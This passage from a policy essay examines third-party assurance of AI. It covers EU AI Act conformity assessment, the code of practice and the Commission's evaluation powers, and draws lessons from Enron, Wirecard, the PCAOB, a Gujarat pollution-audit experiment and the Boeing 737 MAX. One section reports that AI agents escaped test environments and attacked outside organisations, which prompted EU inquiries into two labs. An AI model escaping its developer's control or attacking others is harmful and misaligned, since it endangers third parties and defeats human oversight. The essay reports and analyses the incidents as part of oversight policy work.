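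The Commission can extend the notified-body requirement to these other uses without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough certifiers. The power is useful, but the act sets no date for using it, and the medical device bottleneck suggests that a shortage of certifiers could be an argument against extending the requirement for a long time.

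### Harmonised standards

The act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but an engineer needs to know what to measure and how. *Harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the details. Authorities presume that a maker who follows the standards meets the corresponding legal requirements.

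The maker of a biometric system can do its own assessment only if harmonised standards exist and it has applied them in full. If there are no standards, and the Commission hasn't written its own specifications as a substitute, the maker must hire a notified body, which would have no agreed criteria to apply either. The EU is using outside assessors partly as a replacement for clear criteria, although the Digital Services Act audits suggest that assessors without criteria tend to fall back on checking paperwork.

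The standards are late, and so are the national authorities that designate certifiers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives these delays as the reasons for postponing the duties, most of which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply then even if the standards are not ready.

A maker that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before its duties begin can keep selling the same model without certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption may not last long for an AI system that needs frequent updates. But it gives makers a reason to rush a product out in November 2027, and perhaps to put off a safety improvement that would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

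### Checking the model that people actually use

When the act requires a notified body to assess a biometric system, the process looks rather like the one that failed with PIP. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the body examines the maker's quality management system and technical documentation, then carries out surveillance.

Assessors can use more evidence than TÜV Rheinland's auditors did. They can examine training data and run their own tests if the maker's tests do not satisfy them. As a last resort, they can ask for access to the model. But the annex makes testing during later audits optional and does not require surprise visits, which makers of medical devices still face under medical device law.

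A software company could repeat PIP's deception at little cost by submitting a carefully tested version of its model for assessment, then selling a smaller one, cheaper to run, under the same name and with the same documents. An assessor would catch this by buying the product like any other customer and comparing it with the approved version. Brundage and colleagues include a check of this kind in their second assurance level.

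The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not for changes that the maker planned and documented at the original assessment. This exemption is sensible for a system that keeps learning, which might otherwise need recertification after every update. But a vague description of planned changes could cover almost anything, so that description is one of the most important documents for the assessor to read.

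The 2026 amendments improve how assessors are chosen for a small group of systems. A biometric company can normally pick any notified body and pay it. If one company develops both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it, and the system needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible for arranging the assessment. The Commission appoints a notified body to act on its behalf and can withdraw the job immediately if that body does it badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly but cannot replace it.

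This is close to the arrangement that worked for Energy Star, where the programme chose the verifier, but it covers very few products. It mostly excludes AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and most other high-risk systems don't need an external assessor.

Notified bodies must carry liability insurance and be independent of the companies they assess, according to the European Commission's *Article 31* page. The act does not settle whether a person harmed by a wrongly certified system can sue the certifier, so national courts could disagree, as they did over PIP.

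### General-purpose models and the code of practice

No notified body has to approve a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. Instead, developers must evaluate their most capable models and reduce any "systemic risks", which include loss of human control and help with biological weapons. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties.

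Outside testing was among the most disputed parts of the code. While experts were still drafting it, Soder and Oueslati argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025) that developers who only test themselves are writing and grading their own exams. They asked how the EU could exempt these models when it requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. They also pointed out that small companies building on a model have too little bargaining power to demand evidence of its safety from a large developer.

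The bargaining argument is good, but the historical examples are less helpful. Soder and Oueslati cite Enron and Wirecard as proof that companies can't be trusted to check themselves. But both companies had outside auditors who approved their accounts for years, and PIP's implants also had an outside assessor. These cases support better outside checks, which are harder to require in a code than outside checks of any quality.

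Soder and Oueslati proposed requiring outside assessment unless a developer could not find a qualified assessor after a four-week search. The final code came close to this. Its signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

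External evaluators need relevant expertise and must be able to keep information secure. The developer has to give them adequate access and time. It may not store or analyse their tests without permission, because it could use the test questions to train its next model to pass them.

The developer still chooses the evaluator and judges whether a candidate is qualified, so a developer that didn't want outside testing could set demanding criteria and then report that nobody met them. The AI Office would see this explanation, because signatories must send the office a report on each model. The evaluators test only the model, and the code does not ask them to judge whether the developer's overall approach to risk is good enough. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. It must still comply with the act but can demonstrate compliance in its own way.

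### What the Commission can do itself

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint outside experts to do this, so the Commission does not have to rely on evaluators chosen by developers.

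*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission very strong powers of access. The Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, inspect and modify the system while it is running, and obtain every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do. PIP's staff always knew when the auditors were coming. An AI developer will also know that the Commission has asked for access, but it may not be able to find out which questions the evaluators put to the model.

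When it selects experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is reasonable but could be hard to apply, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models mostly got it by working with the developers. The regulation does not ban them outright, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for expertise.

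If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of a model or have it withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence that the developer broke the law. Fines for developers go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

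The European approach gives government staff much more of the work and responsibility than the FRONTIER Act as introduced does. An American IVO would have to report on the largest developers every six months, while the Commission chooses when to examine them. The European approach avoids a verifier that depends on its clients for income, but it will achieve little if the AI Office has too few skilled people or the Commission is reluctant to use its powers.

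### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), so as of 6 December the formal investigations were still a reported plan.

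Opening proceedings would be a step towards a fine. The Commission can evaluate a model without opening them, so it could already be examining the models involved.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests "in real world conditions". The amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

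The companies could argue that they were running internal tests, which the exemption is meant to cover. The Commission could answer that a test becomes a real-world test when it reaches a real company's computers, whatever the developer intended. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument seems more promising for models already on sale, because their developers have continuing duties to manage systemic risk.

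If the companies' reading is right, the act has a large gap. A model can do damage before anyone sells it, and developers often keep their most capable models in-house for months. The Commission would have employee-level access to released models but might have no authority over an unreleased model that escaped its developer's control. Illinois's audit law explicitly covers the risks of internal use.

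### Certificates for AI management systems

Anthropic held a certificate for responsible AI management while its agents were causing these incidents. It had announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's management system, not the safety of any model, so the incidents don't contradict it.

To meet ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, and keep improving its procedures. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers. It chooses which of the standard's suggested controls to apply and explains why it left out the others. An auditor then checks whether the management system meets the standard and whether staff follow it. The standard sets no maximum level of risk, and an auditor can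 issue a certificate without testing a model.

Certifying a management system can still be useful. A company that records its decisions and investigates its mistakes is more likely to catch the next one, so a customer may reasonably prefer it. But TÜV Rheinland also examined PIP's management system, which appeared sound, so a customer who wants to know whether a particular model is safe should ask for test results and check whether the certificate's scope covers that model's development.

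ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates. It builds on the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars them from consulting on the systems they certify and requires them to return for regular surveillance audits. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and for the time spent on an audit. Accreditors can use it to check certifiers, much as they check the certifiers for Energy Star. This should exclude firms that know nothing about AI, but a certificate can still show only that an organization meets ISO/IEC 42001.

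An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not give a company the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard under the AI Act. European standards organisations set out to write a separate quality management standard because ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives, whereas the act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

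## Financial auditors and the board that inspects them

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to pay outside accountants to audit their books since the 1930s. As with Europe's notified bodies, the client pays the checker, but financial auditors have had much longer to learn what goes wrong. After an especially bad failure in 2001, Congress created a public body to inspect the auditors, and several proposals for AI auditing are modeled on it.

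### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts every year. In late 2001, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by more than half a billion dollars since 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy within weeks.

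In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor who refused to approve the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Together, the fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived without Enron. The partner in charge of the audit had much more to lose, because a career in the Houston office depended heavily on Enron.

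Andersen also had an internal safeguard, a group of accounting experts whom its audit teams were supposed to consult. One of the experts, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Around the same time, senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep Enron.

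Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had given up auditing and nearly all of its 85,000 employees had left.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. They can still give tax advice with the approval of the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors. That committee now hires and oversees the auditor, a job that executives had often done in practice. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can keep the client indefinitely.

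Before 2002, accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and most others every three years. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the auditors it inspects. No more than two of its five members may be accountants.

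The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Congress had protected members from dismissal without good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audited company still pays its auditor and can replace it. But the act made it harder for executives to punish a strict auditor, and it gave auditors a reason to fear someone other than the client.

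### What a deficiency rate measures

PCAOB inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits and go through the work behind them. The most serious findings appear in Part I.A of the inspection report, which lists audits where the firm lacked enough evidence for the opinion it had signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms:

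| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The rate across all the firms the PCAOB inspected fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

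A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. If an auditor accepts a client's estimate of what its warehouse stock is worth without testing it, the estimate may still be right. An auditor can also follow every standard and miss a clever fraud. Deficiency rates don't describe audits in general either, because the board selects most of the audits it inspects by risk. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) likewise states that the reports are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The center represents the audit industry and so has an interest in that view, but the view is correct.

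The latest improvement is large enough to look suspicious. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, examines it in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The Big Four's combined rate for 2025 was 8%, but it would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. Kramer puts the odds of a drop that big from 2024 happening by chance at one in 14,000.

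That calculation rules out luck only if the inspectors picked similar audits in both years. It also doesn't show whether the audits got better or the inspectors got more lenient. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, which either can do privately. Part of the evidence is that the board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026. This evidence is thin, and Kramer more or less admits it by describing the theory as one speculation piled on another. Outsiders can't settle the question because the draft reports are confidential by law. The firms may show the drafts to their clients' audit committees, and Kramer suggests that the committees ask to see them.

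Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from the board's current and former employees. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case. A firm that audits AI systems could improve its paperwork in the same way if it knew which of its assessments an inspector would examine.

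### The board in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. That July, SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out the board's chair, Erica Williams. The SEC then gave the job to Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner (Ho 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). Only one of the five previous members stayed.

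The board's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and the chair's salary fell by 52% (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). Atkins called the cuts "a crucial check on the considerable authority" that the board has over audit firms (CFO Brew, 2026, *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed*). The board has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, about 12% less than in 2025, but the SEC still has to approve it.

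The new leadership has also changed the board's work. The board proposed dropping a rule, adopted in 2024, that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Logothetis also wants inspectors to use the firms' own internal assessments to find risky audits (Bloomberg Law 2026, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*). The firms probably know where their weak audits are, but they have a reason not to point inspectors towards them.

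Other changes point the opposite way. Logothetis says the new approach could let the board inspect more audits, and in November the board created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). But its five-year strategy aims enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Careless auditing of a company that happens to be sound causes no such damage, so the board might tell audit firms less about their bad habits until one causes financial losses.

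It is too early to say whether inspections have become weaker. The SEC can overrule the board and remove its leaders, which is one feature of an institution that plans for its own failure. But the SEC can just as easily use this power against a board it considers too strict.

### Wirecard

In 2014, the European Union limited the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients and generally required large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years. Germany set up a new audit regulator in 2016. These changes did not prevent the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, in June 2020.

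Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in bank accounts that a trustee managed in Asia. The money probably never existed. EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for a decade. According to the Financial Times, EY went at least three years without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash to confirm the balance directly. It relied instead on documents from the trustee and Wirecard. TÜV Rheinland had a similar problem with the breast implant maker PIP, whose staff chose what the auditors saw.

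Outsiders again noticed the problem first. Financial Times journalists had questioned Wirecard's accounts for years, and Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists and temporarily banning investors from making new bets against Wirecard's shares. In April 2020, KPMG, which Wirecard had hired for a special investigation, reported that it could not verify the money was there. EY then refused to approve the latest accounts, and Wirecard collapsed within days. In 2023 the audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients in Germany for two years.

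Consulting fees don't seem to have been the main problem here. Independence rules give an auditor less reason to overlook problems, but they can't ensure that it checks with the bank.

### The expectation gap

After a scandal like this, auditors often say that the public misunderstands what an audit is. An auditor offers "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Many people instead take a clean audit opinion to mean that a company is healthy and its managers are honest. Accountants have called this the *expectation gap* since the 1970s.

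"Material" means large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit, so at a company that earns €200 million the auditor would mostly ignore errors below €10 million. Auditors also test a sample of transactions rather than every one. The auditor's opinion could be correct even if the company went bankrupt a year later.

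In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what they deliver into three parts. Some expectations are unreasonable, some are reasonable but missing from auditing standards, and some are already in the standards but auditors fail to meet them. Each part needs a different remedy. Explaining audits better helps only with unreasonable expectations. It would not have helped at Wirecard, where anyone could reasonably expect the auditor to check that €1.9 billion existed.

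The gap will probably be wider for AI, at least at first. Accountants have detailed standards for what reasonable assurance requires, while the proposed AI Assurance Levels have only been outlined so far.

### The Gujarat experiment

This history shows very little about what would happen if clients stopped choosing and paying their auditors, because hardly anyone has tried it. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes the experiment.

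Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and measured what came out of the chimneys and drains. The system already had several common safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors.

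The safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about $500 on average for an audit, but a thorough audit of a typical textile plant cost about $850, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements. Several auditors with the best reputations told the researchers that they had cut back or left the business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market, where low prices drive out sellers of good cars.

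The researchers took 473 plants, most of them in textiles, and randomly chose 233 for a new system. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $960 per plant from a central pool, which was enough to pay for a proper audit.
- Independent technical teams went back to the plants and repeated the measurements for a random 20% of visits, typically about six days later. Auditors knew that this might happen.
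- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of airborne particle readings as just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it). Independent teams measuring the same pollutant found only 19% of readings in that range, and the true levels were usually higher. Under the new system, the auditors' share fell to 39%, compared with 14% in the independent measurements. The auditors had become much more honest, but they evidently still misreported some results.

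The version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* estimates that the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives mattered and that the researchers had not simply attracted better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also about 0.2 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. That difference is modest, roughly enough to move a plant from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, but the researchers had not changed the pollution limits or the penalties.

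A second part of the experiment raised government inspections of randomly chosen plants from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues think that penalties were too remote from the inspections to change behaviour. The estimated effects of honest audits and extra inspections are too close together, and too uncertain, to establish that honest audits work better.

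The experiment has another limitation for anyone who wants to copy it. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the results can't show which of them did most of the work. A reformer who adopts only the cheapest one should not expect the whole effect. (Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.)

### A market with few clients and few auditors

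Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and plenty of auditors who could measure smoke, whereas frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen large developers and few organisations able to audit them.

Paying auditors from a central fund should carry over easily to AI. A levy on six rich companies is simpler to collect than one on hundreds of textile mills, and a compulsory fee already funds the PCAOB's oversight. Preventing developers from choosing their auditors should also still work, because an auditor that the client cannot rehire gains no future audits by being lenient.

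Assigning auditors at random helps less when there are few to choose from. With three qualified auditors, each would get the same developer about every third year, and only one of them might know enough about biological weapons. An official may have to match auditors to developers by skill, which gives the companies one person to lobby. Auditors might also want consulting contracts, jobs or free access to models from developers. In Gujarat, many auditors also worked as environmental consultants, so the new system did not depend on removing every such tie.

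Re-checks are the hardest part to copy. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney six days later and compare the results. For AI, a second team could rerun a test for hacking ability or count how many agent sessions the developer actually monitors. But two competent teams might disagree about whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, and they would have no comparable measurement to settle it.

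Having few auditors also makes it difficult to punish one. After Andersen's collapse, four firms were left to audit most large companies, and Kramer estimates that their clients make up about 80% of the American stock market's value. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial. It was widely understood that they did so partly because a conviction could have left only three large audit firms. If there were only three AI auditors, banning one for a bad audit would remove a third of the market's capacity. Officials would need a penalty that is milder than a ban but still serious, such as a fine or a year without new clients.

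### An auditor of AI auditors

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues (2022) drew on the PCAOB to propose an oversight board for AI audits, inside a public agency or as a separate institution. The board would set the scope of audits, discipline auditors, and decide whether to ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. The paper also saw significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. These arrangements go further than Sarbanes-Oxley and are close to what the Gujarat experiment tested.

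Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit whose standards would need government approval. It could pay more than the civil service, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. Among other checks, it would have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This is similar to Gujarat's re-checks and is probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because an inspector who only reads the first auditor's files will find missing paperwork much more easily than a wrong conclusion.

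They also worry that one government could capture the body, and suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its directors. The PCAOB's past two years make this suggestion look better than it did in January, when the paper came out. But it would be hard to achieve, because the United States may not accept foreign governments dismissing the people who supervise audits of its most important companies. A board that answers to five governments could also easily avoid answering to any of them. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is simpler and has one official license IVOs.

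A newer problem is that auditors increasingly use AI themselves. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit's independence partly by who appoints and pays the auditor and partly by whether the auditor and the audited system rely on the same AI model. If they do, they will tend to miss the same things.

Suppose a developer's own checks and an auditor's checks each miss 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, both will overlook 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. More generally, when each misses a share *p* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both overlook is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.5, both overlook 5.5% of faults, more than five times as many. An auditor could satisfy every rule about money in Sarbanes-Oxley and still miss many of the same faults as the developer.

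### Making a profession of it

Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, while accountants must pass exams and can lose their licences. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people with experience in AI assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs to understand the technology, the law and risk management, but disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should certify people. Some worried that standards would narrow the work to what those standards cover.

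Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, which makes sense because testing a hiring tool has little in common with testing whether a model can help make a virus. They also define a third party more strictly than most writers do, as a reviewer with no contract with the audited organisation. By that definition, Andersen was a second party to Enron, and nearly every financial auditor today is a second party to its clients.

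Exams are a limited safeguard. EY paid a $100 million penalty in 2022 because many of its auditors had cheated on tests they needed for their licences, including tests on ethics, and the firm had then misled investigators. KPMG's 2019 settlement also covered cheating on training exams. Even without cheating, certification can show that people know the rules, as Andersen's partners did, but not that they will follow them.

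The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. It favoured certifying professionals in the long run because it judged that technical standards were not mature enough for the other two. As a first step, the government planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of required skills. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

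The order is reasonable, since accrediting a firm means little when nobody agrees on what it should do. But under the plan, clients would still hire and pay their own auditors. The roadmap identifies auditors' lack of access to information as a problem, but it proposes guidance on good practice, which a developer can ignore. Gujarat's auditors were qualified and certified, and most of the improvement came after somebody other than the client started choosing, paying and checking them.

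Audit firms are asking for rules as well. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who runs the firm that audits against the AIUC-1 standard, complains that the White House accord does not define who may assess an AI developer or what independence requires. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless competitors who undercut them.

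Both firms would gain from rules that favour established auditors, so their views on who should qualify deserve some suspicion. But the Enron and Gujarat cases support the two complaints fairly well. Andersen had done internal auditing for Enron and then audited the results, and Gujarat's better auditors left because cheap, false reports had driven down the price of audits.

Accountants are meanwhile extending the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's security controls. Many software companies buy these reports because customers ask for them before trusting a supplier with their data. Desai describes a new offering from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1's technical tests of AI agents. The combination improves on a SOC 2 report alone, which reveals little about how an agent behaves, but the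 client still hires the auditor.

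## Aircraft certification, the Boeing 737 MAX and accident investigation

When the US government certifies a new Boeing airliner, Boeing's own employees do much of the checking, whereas financial auditors work for a different firm from the one they audit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, approves each aircraft design with a type certificate and each finished aircraft with an airworthiness certificate. The law lets it delegate much of the work for both certificates.

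### Why the regulator uses the manufacturer's staff

In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began appointing private engineers, inspectors and pilots to carry out particular checks. The aircraft industry then grew faster than the agency, which started delegating to whole companies in the 1950s, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). That rule created the present programme, under which a manufacturer sets up an internal unit to represent the FAA. The unit's members judge whether designs and test results meet the agency's requirements.

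The arrangement has considerable advantages. Certifying an airliner takes thousands of such judgments, and the people who best understand a new flight computer usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA can save its own staff for whatever is new or dangerous, but it relies largely on the manufacturer to identify what that is.

The unit's members also depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

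### The software that the FAA did not understand

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an update of an airliner from 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and again after the pilots had corrected it.

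The fullest account of how this passed certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA heard |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes four seconds. | Nothing, as far as investigators could find, although at least four of Boeing's FAA representatives knew |
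| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed. | No evidence that the representative told the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS that could act at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. | The officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash |
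| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed them. | The representative did not pass them on |

The redesigned MCAS could move the stabiliser about four times as far each time it activated, but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He later told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had been slow to respond to it.

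Boeing also had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blames the FAA, whose offices shared information badly and whose managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff in 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much.

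### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that the crew had cut the power. The next day, MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down more than 20 times. The new crew didn't know that cutting the power had helped. They lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

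The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis from December 2018, which the House committee made public a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

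Poor maintenance contributed to the first crash. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise and deal with MCAS activating by mistake, an assumption the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised in September 2019. Boeing had simulated the mistaken activation but not the sensor failure that would cause it, which also set off several other alarms. The test pilots therefore had an easier problem than the crews who died. Brundage and colleagues warn AI auditors about the same kind of mistake, describing parts that are safe separately but not together.

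Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee acknowledges that some failures to inform the FAA broke no rule. For example, Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents recording the test pilot's ten-second reaction time. If so, a compliance audit might have passed the MAX.

### What Congress changed and what Boeing got back

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but closed some of these gaps. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve new members of the manufacturer's unit, and supervisors who interfere with the unit's work face penalties.

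The act also ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, the review panel included people from NASA, airlines, labour unions and other manufacturers. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with the unit, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

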